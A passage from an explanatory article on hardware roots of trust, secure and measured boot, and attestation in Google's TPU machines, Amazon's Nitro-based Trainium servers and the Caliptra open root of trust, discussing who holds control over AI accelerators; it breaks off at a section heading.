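# Security of Google, Amazon and Microsoft AI chips and the Caliptra open root of trust

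## What does a root of trust do, and who controls it?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium and Microsoft designs Maia, each mainly for its own data centres. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, sells its chips to cloud companies, including these three. The security of an accelerator begins with a root of trust, a small piece of hardware and unchangeable code that the machine's other security checks depend on. The root of trust controls or records which software the chip starts with, and it protects the keys the chip uses to prove its identity.

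No lower layer of the machine checks a root of trust. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted". Under the ISO/IEC definition, reproduced in the *root of trust* entry of the Estonian security glossary AKIT, the component has to behave as expected because nobody can detect when it does not. Anyone who relies on the machine therefore relies on the people who designed that component and on whoever holds its keys.

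### From power-on to a signed report

When an accelerator is switched on, it first runs firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip before and beneath any operating system. NIST explains that firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. Regenscheid (2017) wrote in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft of US government guidance, that one machine may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers that run their own firmware. An attacker who alters that firmware can plant malware that persists below the operating system, steal data, or leave the machine permanently unusable.

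Protection against this relies on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures, and a physical one, fuses. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Even the smallest change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. In a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs the hash of a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact file. A fuse is a bit in the chip that can be set once and never reset, so later software cannot alter what the fuses hold.

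Secure boot combines the three: the chip starts only if its firmware carries a valid signature from an approved key. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* specification gives the usual sequence. (The project is an industry body that publishes shared data-centre designs; a Microsoft engineer edited this one, with contributors from Google, Facebook and Intel among others.)

1. Whoever first sets up the chip, normally its vendor, burns a hash of a public signing key into the fuses.
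2. At every start, code in read-only memory copies the public key and the first piece of firmware from outside storage into memory inside the chip. It copies both before checking either, so that an attacker cannot swap them between the check and the use.
3. The same code hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses.
4. If the two match, it uses the key to check the signature on the firmware, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Otherwise it tries another copy, logs the failure and goes into recovery, where the same signature rule applies.
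5. The first piece of firmware then checks the next piece, and so on upwards.

The fuses hold the hash of a key rather than of the firmware, so the vendor can issue new firmware without changing the chip's hardware. The Open Compute Project recommends using that key to sign a list of other keys, which then sign the firmware. This lets the most valuable private key stay offline most of the time.

A signature on old firmware stays valid after someone finds a vulnerability in that firmware, so an attacker could still reinstall the old version and exploit the vulnerability. Vendors therefore put a security version number in the signed firmware, and the chip refuses or reports anything below a set minimum. If a signing key leaks, the chip needs a way to revoke it. One additional fuse can be enough to do this.

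Measured boot works differently. The chip records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads, and need not block anything. In Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, which documents open firmware for Arm processors, the record is a register *R* that software can change in only one way. When a new piece of firmware with hash *m* loads, the chip computes

*R*(new) = H( *R*(old) ‖ *m* )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Each value of *R* thus depends on everything that loaded before it, and malicious firmware that loads late cannot erase the trace of its own loading. The very first code goes unmeasured. Everybody simply has to trust it, which is what makes it the root.

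Good measurements cover settings as well as code. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, for an open root of trust that chip designers build into their processors, gives the example of debug mode, which can let an operator read any customer's unencrypted data straight from the chip's registers. A report that listed only the firmware would not show whether debug mode was on.

A record is of little use unless the reader knows which chip produced it. The chip therefore needs a device identity, which is a key pair derived from a secret unique to that chip, together with a certificate that identifies its manufacturer. In *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices*, Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne (2018) prefer to create this identity in a secure factory, where the device generates its first key pair and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. The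 private key never needs to leave the chip.

Attestation combines these parts. The chip signs a report of its identity and of the firmware and settings it started with, usually including a random number that the other side has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives internet engineers a common vocabulary for the subject and divides the receiving side into a verifier and a relying party. The verifier compares the report with known good values, which typically come from the manufacturer, and applies a policy. The relying party then acts on the result. In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer releases an AI model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass.

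### Measuring and enforcing

Suppose a technician swaps an accelerator's firmware for a version that copies out customers' data. A chip that enforces signature checks will not run the new firmware, because it lacks a valid signature. A chip that only measures firmware will run it, but the next attestation report will contain an unfamiliar hash. Any response must then come from outside the chip. A customer's server may withhold its data, or the operator may pull the machine from service. Neither happens if nobody requests the report, or if its only reader is the manager who ordered the swap.

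An enforcing chip will run anything with a valid signature, including spyware that the key holder signed willingly or under pressure. Measurement can expose such a change because the new firmware has a new hash. The engineers who presented Caliptra at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference, compared it to a door that records who enters a room but not the furniture inside. The record helps only those who can read it and know which hashes to expect.

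The two methods work well together. Trusted Firmware-A authenticates each image, if that option is on, and then measures it. Measurement can also lead indirectly to enforcement. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a device to reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the device's health. With such a timer, the party that judges the reports also helps determine whether the machine keeps running.

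### Four roles and four powers

Four parties have a stake in what a chip runs. How many separate organisations they amount to varies a great deal.

| Role | Meaning | TPU, Trainium or Maia in its designer's own data centre | Nvidia chip in a cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Makes the chip and signs its firmware first | Google, Amazon or Microsoft | Nvidia |
| Owner | Has bought or holds the chip and may add its own signing key | The same company | The cloud company, or a firm that leases it the chips |
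| Operator | Runs the data centre, through its staff | The same company | The cloud company |
| Tenant | Runs work on the operator's machines | A cloud customer, or a team inside the company | A cloud customer |

Palmer and colleagues point out that the party that decides which firmware may run on a device need not have bought it or even possess it. In the servers they describe, that party is typically the manufacturer, whose keys are in place when the machine ships. An owner who wants a say in that decision needs a way to install a key as well. Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, wrote an Open Compute Project specification for this, in which the owner adds a signature to the vendor's.

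Control of a chip divides into four powers: approving firmware, issuing identities, judging attestations, and revoking or disabling.

Only the holder of the private key that matches the fuses, and anyone that holder delegates to, can approve firmware. Under the Open Compute Project's specification, a chip that requires signatures from both manufacturer and customer must enforce both equally, so that neither can override the other. The specification also forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys or recovery keys. These rules apply only to products that conform to the specification, so a buyer still has to find out whether a particular chip does.

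Whoever signs device certificates can issue identities. The signer could certify a piece of software as a genuine chip, and that software could then attest to any firmware. Palmer and colleagues warn that attackers may also trick an honest signer into certifying a software clone, or real hardware with the attackers' key inside. Owners can depend less on the vendor by running their own certifying service. Birkholz and colleagues note that owners often want such a service to vouch only for devices they possess, because physical possession of a device opens up further attacks on it.

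Verifying attestations looks like the easiest of the four to share among multiple parties. One device can produce reports for several verifiers, and each additional verifier needs only access to the reports and a trustworthy list of known-good values. But a verifier can enforce its verdict only if it controls something the machine needs, such as a decryption key or network access.

"Revoking" and "disabling" can refer to several actions with different effects. Revoking a chip's certificate tells others to stop trusting the chip, but the chip keeps computing. Revoking a signing key or raising the minimum security version number takes effect at the next start. Some hardware can stop a machine immediately. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) describes Google's Titan, a separate security chip that can hold a server board in reset at any time.

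Shared control would mean dividing these four powers among different parties so that none of them could change what a chip will run, or whether it runs, without another's consent. Whether this is possible matters to people who worry about one actor seizing a large amount of AI computing power. A company's leadership, a government or an intruder with all four powers over a large fleet of accelerators could use the whole fleet for its own ends. Nobody else could veto this, and perhaps nobody else would have a reliable warning.

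Some of the technology for sharing control of a chip is old. Palmer and colleagues say their scheme for recording who controls a device extends "trivially" to critical commands that need several signatures. That claim is about the logic inside the chip, and it doesn't settle who would hold the other keys or why the party that now holds all of them would agree.

### On the board or inside the processor

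A root of trust can be a separate chip on the circuit board (discrete) or a block inside the processor it protects (integrated). Titan is a discrete chip wired between a processor and the flash memory that stores the firmware, so every read of the firmware passes through it. Many older security chips are not on that path, and an attacker can ignore them until the machine needs a secret they hold.

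McCune and Altherr argue for the separate chip partly because it gives owners more control. The integrated mechanisms available at the time, such as Intel's Boot Guard, were opaque, hard for independent researchers to study, and tied to one manufacturer's processors. A separate chip works with processors from many makers, and an owner can choose or build its own. It can also run alongside the manufacturer's mechanism, so that a corrupt insider at one of the two organisations could not defeat both. McCune and Altherr present this as defence in depth, but it is also a small-scale form of shared control. The drawbacks were modest: slower firmware reads at start-up, and about twice the flash storage for an update scheme that hides the delay.

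The weak point of a discrete root of trust is the wiring between the security chip and the processor. An attacker with physical access to the board can insert a small device, called an interposer, into this connection. The security chip then reads and approves the genuine firmware while the processor receives something else. If the processor sends its measurements to the security chip over such a wire, the attacker can substitute the hashes of good firmware, and the security chip will put a valid signature on a false report. According to the CHIPS Alliance, a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass a discrete root of trust this way. Microsoft's Project Kirkland aims to secure the connection between a processor's own root of trust and a separate security chip, according to the market-research firm ABI Research.

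An integrated root of trust keeps the critical wires inside the silicon. An attacker has to open the package or disturb the chip from outside with well-timed voltage or electromagnetic pulses, and both take more skill and equipment than clipping a device onto a board. But Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve removing the package lid. The CHIPS Alliance also concedes that anyone with physical access can easily block updates and recovery wherever the root of trust is located, so integration mainly protects the accuracy of the chip's attestation report.

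How much exposed wiring matters depends on whom the root of trust is meant to restrain. A company worried about remote hackers can guard its buildings and accept some exposed wiring. But under shared control, the other parties need to check the operator, whose staff can take any board off the rack, and this favours the integrated design. Integration also gives control of the root of trust back to the company that makes the processor, which is what McCune and Altherr objected to.

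Many servers use both kinds. The first root-of-trust specifications from the Open Compute Project (2020) defined one root of trust for the whole machine and another on each peripheral, which reports to the first. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the project's later S.O.L.I.D. requirements also call for a root of trust in accelerators, measured firmware and protection against rollback. Caliptra addresses the complaint about opacity by publishing the design of the block inside the processor, but each chip's vendor still has to build it in.

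## How does Google secure the machines that hold its TPUs?

Google protects its data-centre machines mainly with Titan, the separate security chip described above. Google engineers designed the first Titan chips in 2014 and kept the chip's logic design in-house to make hidden backdoors less likely, according to *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017). Newer accounts come from three Google documents, last updated in May 2024, September 2024 and January 2025, each with a notice that it reflects Google's practice at the time of writing. They predate the TPUs that Google announced in 2026, so details may differ on the newest machines.

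According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (January 2025), Titan can protect a CPU, a machine learning accelerator, or a baseboard management controller, the small processor staff use to manage a server remotely. The document does not name TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief on a service for phone users, provides better evidence that TPU machines carry Titan, because it describes Titan as anchoring their attestation.

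### From reset to release

When the power comes on, Titan takes the processor it guards through the following start-up.

1. Titan holds the processor in reset, so that it cannot execute anything, and begins to run its own unchangeable code from read-only memory.
2. Titan tests all its memory, including the read-only part, for signs of tampering.
3. The unchangeable code checks the signature on Titan's own firmware. It also mixes the identity of that firmware into the keys that Titan derives, so different firmware ends up with different keys.
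4. Titan loads the firmware it has just checked.
5. That firmware checks the signature on the contents of the boot flash, the memory that holds the processor's first firmware. The processor cannot read the flash until the check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the processor from reset.
7. The processor's firmware finishes the set-up and may start further software. It can measure that software and send the results to Titan.

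Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, because the company knows what the processor ran from the first instruction onward. Titan enforces signatures up to the sixth step. After that, the processor's firmware has to check whatever it loads next, and Titan can keep the measurements.

Titan checks signatures again whenever somebody tries to write new firmware to the flash, so an intruder who has taken over a server's operating system cannot leave a backdoor there for the next start. The check also gives Google some protection if a CPU maker's own method of authenticating updates is flawed.

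As with any discrete root of trust, the exposed wiring between it and the CPU remains a weak point. The threats listed in Google Cloud's May 2024 document on boot integrity include an attacker who taps this wiring to steal the machine's credentials. Newer Titan machines counter this with an additional root of trust inside the processor, and Google is working on a standard defence that involves Caliptra.

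### How a Titan chip gets its identity

Titan chips receive their identities in a secure room at the contractor that packages and tests them. The room has a camera in each corner and a door that should open only in operational emergencies. Nobody is inside while the machinery runs.

The chips enter through an enclosure in one wall, and an automated handler connects each one to a device called a Scribe. The Scribe is itself a Titan chip, covered in epoxy with tamper-evident markings. It sends the new chip a provisioning program, and the new chip checks the program's signature with a public key in its own read-only memory. The program makes the new chip generate a random secret and burn it into its fuses. All the chip's later keys derive from this secret, which the Scribe never receives.

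The new chip next produces a record containing its public key, and authenticates the record with a key that is part of its circuit design. The Scribe signs the record with its own unique key and uploads it to a registry at Google. When a machine later joins Google's production network, Google's systems look for the public key of its Titan chip in the registry, where a counterfeit chip would have no entry.

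Anyone who stole a working Scribe could try to use it to vouch for counterfeits. Google therefore lets the Scribe hold its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Each time it starts, the Scribe must fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and no other device can decrypt that copy. Google prepares the encrypted copy offline when a Scribe enters service, at an in-person ceremony that requires *k* of *n* authorised people or keys.

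These precautions protect the factory step well against a dishonest worker. They also leave Google in sole control of issuing identities, because it registers the Scribes and keeps the registry.

### Credentials that only approved software can use

Google's machines identify themselves to one another with machine credentials, each consisting of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. A machine needs a credential before others in the fleet will exchange traffic with it. Google encrypts ("seals") the credential so that Titan will decrypt it only after the machine has started the intended software.

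Google Cloud describes the sealing process as part of an ordinary software update. The system that manages the machines sends the credential service a request listing the software versions a machine should run. The service obtains an encryption key from that machine's Titan. The key is tied to a policy naming those versions, and the service checks that the policy matches the request. It then issues a new credential, encrypts it with Titan's key and stores it on the machine's disk. When the machine next starts, each layer of software measures the one above it. The operating system gets its credential only if the measurements satisfy the policy. Otherwise the machine cannot prove its identity, and it receives no work until automated repairs have fixed it.

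Google calls this implicit attestation, because a machine's ability to use its credential shows that it started the right software. A machine with the wrong software loses its access by default, so sealing, unlike plain measured boot, does not depend on somebody reading a report.

Google uses the same mechanism for revocation. If researchers find a vulnerability in version A of the operating system's kernel, Google issues version B, gives every machine a new credential that only version B can unlock, and revokes the old credentials. A machine still running version A then gets no jobs or user data.

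Flaws in Titan's own firmware need something more, since that firmware helps to enforce the policy. Each Titan firmware image carries a security version number, and the hardware derives a separate chip-unique key for each version. Firmware with version number *x* can obtain the key for version *v* only if

*v* ≤ *x*

Suppose version 7 has a serious flaw and version 8 fixes it. Google seals new credentials with the version 8 key. An attacker who reinstalls version 7, whose signature is still valid, can open secrets sealed to version 7 or earlier, but not the new credentials.

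Whoever controls Google's credential service can thus largely disable a machine by refusing it a credential, because a machine that gets neither jobs nor data is of little use. The processor can still compute, however, and the published description covers ordinary traffic between machines, not the direct links that join TPUs into large clusters. If outsiders ever shared control of Google's fleet, they would benefit from a say in issuing these credentials as well as in firmware.

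### Where Google already requires several people

Google does not let one employee perform the most sensitive of these operations alone. Its documents describe the following rules.

| Operation | Rule | Date of description |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing identity certificates to Titan chips | Offline certificate authority under a quorum of identity administrators | August 2017 |
| Administrative actions on production systems | Multi-party controls, so that no single staff account can cause serious harm | September 2024 |
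| Keeping the root keys for most services | Keys kept offline in security hardware and safes, or held by a "Paxos quorum" of data stores | September 2024 |
| Registering a Scribe | *k*-of-*n* quorum, offline | January 2025 |
| Signing Titan's own firmware | Offline key in dedicated security hardware, behind quorum-based controls | January 2025 |

Unlike the other quorums, the Paxos quorum consists of machines and does not by itself require several people to consent. Paxos is a method for keeping a group of computers in agreement on shared data even when some of them fail.

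The January 2025 document gives no figures for *k* or *n*, and it applies the quorum-protected offline key only to Titan's own firmware. Google states that it signs the boot flash firmware, which Titan checks in the fifth step, but doesn't mention a quorum for that signing key. The key would matter greatly on a TPU machine, because Google uses it to approve what the guarded processor runs. The general rules on administrative actions and root keys may well cover it, but Google doesn't make this clear.

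All the key holders answer to Google. The quorums hinder a rogue employee or an intruder with one stolen account. They would do much less against an order from the company's leadership, which could instruct as many key holders as the quorum requires, though each would at least learn of the order and could refuse or raise the alarm. The cryptography would work just as well if some key holders belonged to another organisation.

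### What staff can reach on a TPU machine

Google groups Titan with several other protections under the name Titanium. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (September 2024) lists the attackers Titanium is meant to stop, including a technician with a legitimate reason to open a machine, an engineer with access to its software, and an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. The design treats every cable, connector and circuit board as untrustworthy and relies on what happens inside each chip's package.

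Many of Google's security measures for these machines are physical. Its motherboards lack the debugging connectors found on ordinary boards, and separate processors encrypt data on its way to disks and networks. The fleet's management system keeps a server out of production unless its peripherals prove their identity and which firmware they are running. If someone pushes out firmware that breaks many machines at once, each machine's main root of trust can use a separate set of signal lines to restore devices from backup copies.

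These measures do not hide a customer's data from an administrator while a chip is processing it. For that, Google uses trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that hide code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. In the September 2024 document, Google promises this isolation from its own administrators when "the CPU or GPU" handles the data. It does not make the same promise for TPUs there, although it includes them among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to verify.

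Google described an equivalent for TPUs in November 2025, when it launched Private AI Compute. This service runs Google's Gemini models on sensitive data from people's phones, such as messages and what is on the screen, and Google promises that only the user can see the data. The ordinary servers in the system use AMD's trusted execution environment (TEE). The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, available from the sixth TPU generation (Trillium) onwards, with security that Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". The main measure Google specifies is that nobody can open a command line or run arbitrary programs on these machines, even in an emergency.

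*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) traces how a phone decides whether to trust a server before sending it anything. The authors work for NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired to review the system. The phone's software contains a public key, and an internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts the phone's messages only for a front-end server that presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns all jobs in Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after checking the server's attestation. The servers behind the front end identify each other through similar tokens, and the last of them passes the request to a TPU machine.

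The phone never checks the TPU's attestation. It trusts the front end, which trusts the next server, and Google's internal systems compare every attestation with internal reference values. As a first step towards outside checking, Google publishes hashes of the server programs before the programs handle any traffic. A hash lets an expert confirm that a program under audit is the one Google listed, but does not reveal what the program does. Google also plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would show whether the machines run only the listed programs.

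### What the outside review found

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute between spring and autumn 2025. They reviewed the overall architecture, including the hardened TPU platform. They looked in more detail at the encrypted connections, the front-end server, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the log of approved programs and some configuration settings. They therefore did not closely examine the TPU's circuits or firmware.

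The reviewers also had to rely on Google for some of their evidence. They lacked the permissions to test whether a crashing program would leave a copy of its memory for engineers to read, so Google crashed three programs while they watched over a shared screen. No copy appeared. They judged the rules on administrators' access appropriate without examining how Google implements them. The most notable flaws they reported had low ratings. One was a timing weakness in the relay that might reveal a user's identity under particular conditions.

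Anderson and colleagues concluded that users get strong protection from malicious insiders. A rogue administrator should not be able to access private data, even with deep access to any number of servers. Google as an organisation still could, for example by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified front-end server that copies everything it receives. The reviewers considered this power unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had failed to adopt.

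The reviewers reason that a chip needs access to the data it works on, so its designer could always build in a way to leak it. In theory, several independent companies could split each AI computation so that none of them saw the real data unless enough of them colluded. But a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle today. This argument about secrecy applies only partly to control, because the reviewers say these methods can already produce a digital signature, which is the operation needed to approve firmware.

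### Proof that a cloud customer can check

Private AI Compute protects people who use Google's own AI services, not companies that rent TPUs to run their own models. In June 2026, Google Cloud was promoting machines with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs that give customers trusted execution environments, and one customer said it needed hardware-signed attestation for both chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that in November 2026 Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to such confidential machines.

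Google plans to close this gap with the TPU 8tx, which it announced on 9 November 2026. AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). The 8tx uses the same accelerator silicon as the TPU 8t, which Google unveiled in April for training models. Its host, the ordinary server processor that feeds data to the accelerators, is an AMD EPYC instead of the 8t's Axion, which is Google's own processor.

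According to AMD, the host's trusted execution environment extends to the TPUs. It checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU works.

Google has not explained why it did not use its own processor. TechRadar suggests that the tested parts of Google's confidential-computing system run only on AMD and Intel chips. The choice adds a second company to the chain of trust. If AMD's usual arrangement applies, the host's attestation will depend on AMD's keys, so Google could not forge that part of a report alone. The TPU's identity would presumably still come from Google.

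Google has yet to deliver much of this. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page, which pitches the 8tx to governments and regulated companies, still listed it as "coming soon" in mid-November, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* noted that Google had given no ship date. Google has also not yet published key security details, including who will issue the TPU's certificate, which firmware the report will cover and whether anyone outside Google can verify it.

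Less information is available about the rest of the eighth generation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a technical account of the 8t and its sister chip for running models, lists scalability, reliability and efficiency as the pillars of TPU design.

Apple will control which software on some of Google's machines can process its users' data, though these machines use Nvidia GPUs rather than TPUs. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would host part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing iPhone users' AI requests, on a platform built with Intel and Nvidia. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's devices will send data only to software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple will publish that software for inspection. If Google changed the software, Apple's devices would stop sending it requests,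 but Apple could not stop Google from using the machines for something else.

### TPUs in other companies' buildings

For years nearly all outside customers had to rent TPUs through Google's cloud. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that Google wanted to sell the chips for use in customers' own data centres, and that Meta was in talks about buying them. Gardizy reported in *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* that Google later confirmed the plan on an earnings call. The plan was under way by 9 November. Vahdat (2026) counted nearly 100 TPU customers in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* and listed deployment in customers' own data centres as the newest use.

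The best-documented buyer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said Google sells TPU systems for customers' data centres, with Anthropic among the buyers, and also supplies TPUs through a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, put Anthropic's demand at about a million TPUs, with some 400,000 bought outright as finished racks and some 600,000 rented through Google Cloud. Oracle has said it will offer TPUs on its cloud, and Google says selected customers will be able to install the 8tx themselves.

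In these sales, Google remains the vendor, but another company takes over as operator and often as owner. Google does not appear to have said publicly who approves or updates the firmware at these sites. If the machines carry Titan as Google has documented it, their Titan chips will accept only Titan firmware that Google has signed. The January 2025 document describes no way for an owner to install its own key, although OpenTitan, the related open-source design, allows ownership to be transferred. If the machines do work this way, the buyer could not change their lowest layer of software without Google.

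It is less clear whether the credential system works in a buyer's data centre, because it depends on Google's internal certificate authority and fleet-management software, and the data centre may not connect to either. If it does connect, Google could in principle cut off machines that it no longer owns. If it does not, Google loses its main way of seeing what the machines run, and the buyer needs another way to block old, vulnerable firmware. The sales contracts may settle these questions, but Google and its customers have not published them.

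## How does Amazon keep its own staff out of Trainium machines?

Amazon rents out Trainium through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. Many of Google's documented staff controls require several employees to approve a sensitive operation. Amazon makes its tenants the stronger promise that no employee has any technical means of reaching their data.

The promise depends on the Nitro system, the hardware and software beneath every type of EC2 machine launched since early 2018. EC2 is the AWS service that rents out computers, usually as virtual machines, which are parts of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. The main public account of Nitro is the whitepaper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024).

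### The parts of a Nitro server

A conventional cloud server runs the provider's management software on the same processors as the customers' programs. Nitro moves nearly all of that software onto Nitro Cards, which are computers inside the server's case with their own processors and firmware. The cards connect the server to networks and storage, encrypt the data that passes through them, and receive Amazon's management commands. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium, also designs the cards.

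Little of Amazon's own software remains on the main board. The Nitro Hypervisor, which divides the processors and memory among virtual machines, has no networking software or command line. The Nitro Security Chip controls the processors' reset lines and screens every attempted write to the memory that holds firmware. This screening matters most when a tenant rents a whole server with no hypervisor, because the tenant's software then runs directly on the processors and could otherwise alter the firmware.

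*The components of the Nitro System*, a chapter of AWS's whitepaper, identifies the Nitro Controller, one of the cards, as the root of trust. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, gives that role to the Nitro Security Chip, but the AWS chapter is more detailed and says the Controller directs the Security Chip.

1. The Controller's processor runs unchangeable code from its own read-only memory. This code measures and verifies the first firmware, which sits in flash memory attached to the card.
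2. The Controller needs further keys to continue, and a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard type of security chip, protects them. If the firmware has changed, the next data stays encrypted and the server immediately goes out of service.
3. The Controller checks the rest of the server's firmware, while the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset.
4. On the Controller's command, the Security Chip releases the processors.
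5. The Controller presents the main board with a read-only drive that holds a signed copy of the hypervisor, and the server starts from that drive.
6. When a tenant orders a virtual machine, Amazon's management network sends a command to the Controller, which passes it to the hypervisor. The hypervisor sets aside memory and processor cores and attaches storage, network connections and any accelerators.
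7. The virtual machine starts the tenant's own operating system.

The second step works like Google's sealed credentials, and the third and fourth closely resemble Google's use of Titan. Nobody can patch the first step's code once the chip is made, so errors in it would be especially serious. AWS reports using model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that its data-centre boot code is free of memory errors.

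### An accelerator at the end of the chain

Trainium is first involved at the sixth step. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, the hypervisor connects the virtual machine directly to the accelerator. The two then exchange data without the hypervisor handling it. Nitro provides the protection by controlling which virtual machines get that connection.

Amazon's public documents describe no root of trust inside Trainium itself. The Nitro Controller manages the firmware installed on a server's other components, presumably including the accelerators, but Amazon does not say whether a Trainium chip checks signatures on its own firmware, has its own device identity or can sign an attestation report. Amazon was not a founder of Caliptra and has not published an equivalent design. Trainium may well have these features, but tenants have no published basis for relying on them.

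AWS likewise lists memory encryption for host processors but not for Trainium. The list covers its own Graviton chips from the second generation, AMD's from the Milan generation and Intel's from Ice Lake. The encryption is meant to stop someone in the data centre from reading data by tapping the wires between a processor and its memory. That attack would be harder on Trainium because its main memory is in the same package as the processor.

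In April 2024, AWS said it planned to let customers send encrypted data into an accelerator and have it decrypted only after checks on the software that would process it. The plan covered Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips and included secure communication between devices. AWSInsider (2024) described it as extending Nitro's encryption beyond ordinary processors. Amazon has since released a way to check the software, described below, but it does not appear to have published how Trainium2 or its successors protect data on the way into the chip or between chips.

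The links between chips matter more as clusters grow. Trainium4 will join up to 1,152 chips in one tightly connected group and is due in the second half of 2027, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese news report from Amazon's annual conference. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Amazon also presented a new Nitro generation there. The whitepaper predates both, so some details may change.

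### What "no operator access" means

Amazon promises "no operator access", where "operator" means an individual AWS employee. Elsewhere in this subject, the word usually means the company that runs the data centre.

AWS states that no person or system, including its most privileged employees, can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a tenant's virtual machine, or read customer data on encrypted storage. This makes subtle faults harder to diagnose, because engineers cannot inspect the live server and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate debugging hardware.

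Staff who maintain a server can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, through APIs. Each request must be authenticated and authorised, and Nitro logs it. According to Amazon, none of the commands can return customer data. Each part of the management network may use only the commands it needs. Amazon has proved mathematically that no incoming message can cause a memory error in the software that reads the commands.

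The last element is that Nitro components never open a connection during normal operation, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. The hypervisor waits for the Controller to contact it, and the Controller waits for Amazon's management network. Even logs and performance figures leave the server only when that network requests them. If a component tries to open a connection, that is a clear sign of a bug or a break-in, and it triggers an alarm. This makes it difficult for an intruder to smuggle data out, but it is less of an obstacle to whoever controls the management network, since they can request data through it.

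Amazon extends the promise to data that a tenant sends to an accelerator, and Wilson's slides state that confidentiality holds "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design". For Trainium, the claim is plausible for remote access, because an employee would need a command that reads the chip or the tenant's virtual machine, and Amazon says it has built none. To protect against someone standing next to the server, Amazon relies partly on guards, locks and access logs, which AWS describes in *Nitro System security in context*.

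### A review of the design

The promise has had one published outside review. Amazon hired NCC Group, the security firm that later examined Google's Private AI Compute, and the firm did the work in early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (the German edition of their report), assessed seven claims:

- Employees cannot log in to the underlying server.
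- Administrative APIs cannot reach customer content there.
- Employees cannot reach customer content in a server's local storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
- Employees cannot read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
- Nitro always logs their use.
- Servers run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and employees cannot put code on them directly.

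Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven. According to their report, a rogue administrator could still interrupt some tenants' work, but should not be able to shut down a large fleet. The worst result should resemble an ordinary hardware failure. Using the APIs requires a digital token that expires quickly and works only for particular resources, and quotas limit how many systems one person's misuse can affect.

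The reviewers based these conclusions mostly on interviews with Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and on documents that Amazon supplied. They did no practical testing and did not examine in detail how Amazon had built any component. The review did not cover the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, their firmware or the physical security of the buildings. Redford and Kuan say they cannot guarantee that the finished system matches the design.

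The reviewers read Amazon's internal documents on an Amazon system and made no copies. Amazon had blacked out parts of one document, which covered the software that distributes Nitro updates. This is unfortunate because someone who controlled the updates could undo every other protection. The missing parts may have been harmless, and the reviewers did not complain about them.

Liguori, an Amazon vice-president, announced in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the firm had affirmed Amazon's claims. The sentence he quotes from the report begins with "As a matter of design". This qualifier is important because a design review can catch a back door that appears in the plans or a maintenance tool that they require, but not a programming error or firmware that deliberately departs from the plans.

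### A promise in the contract

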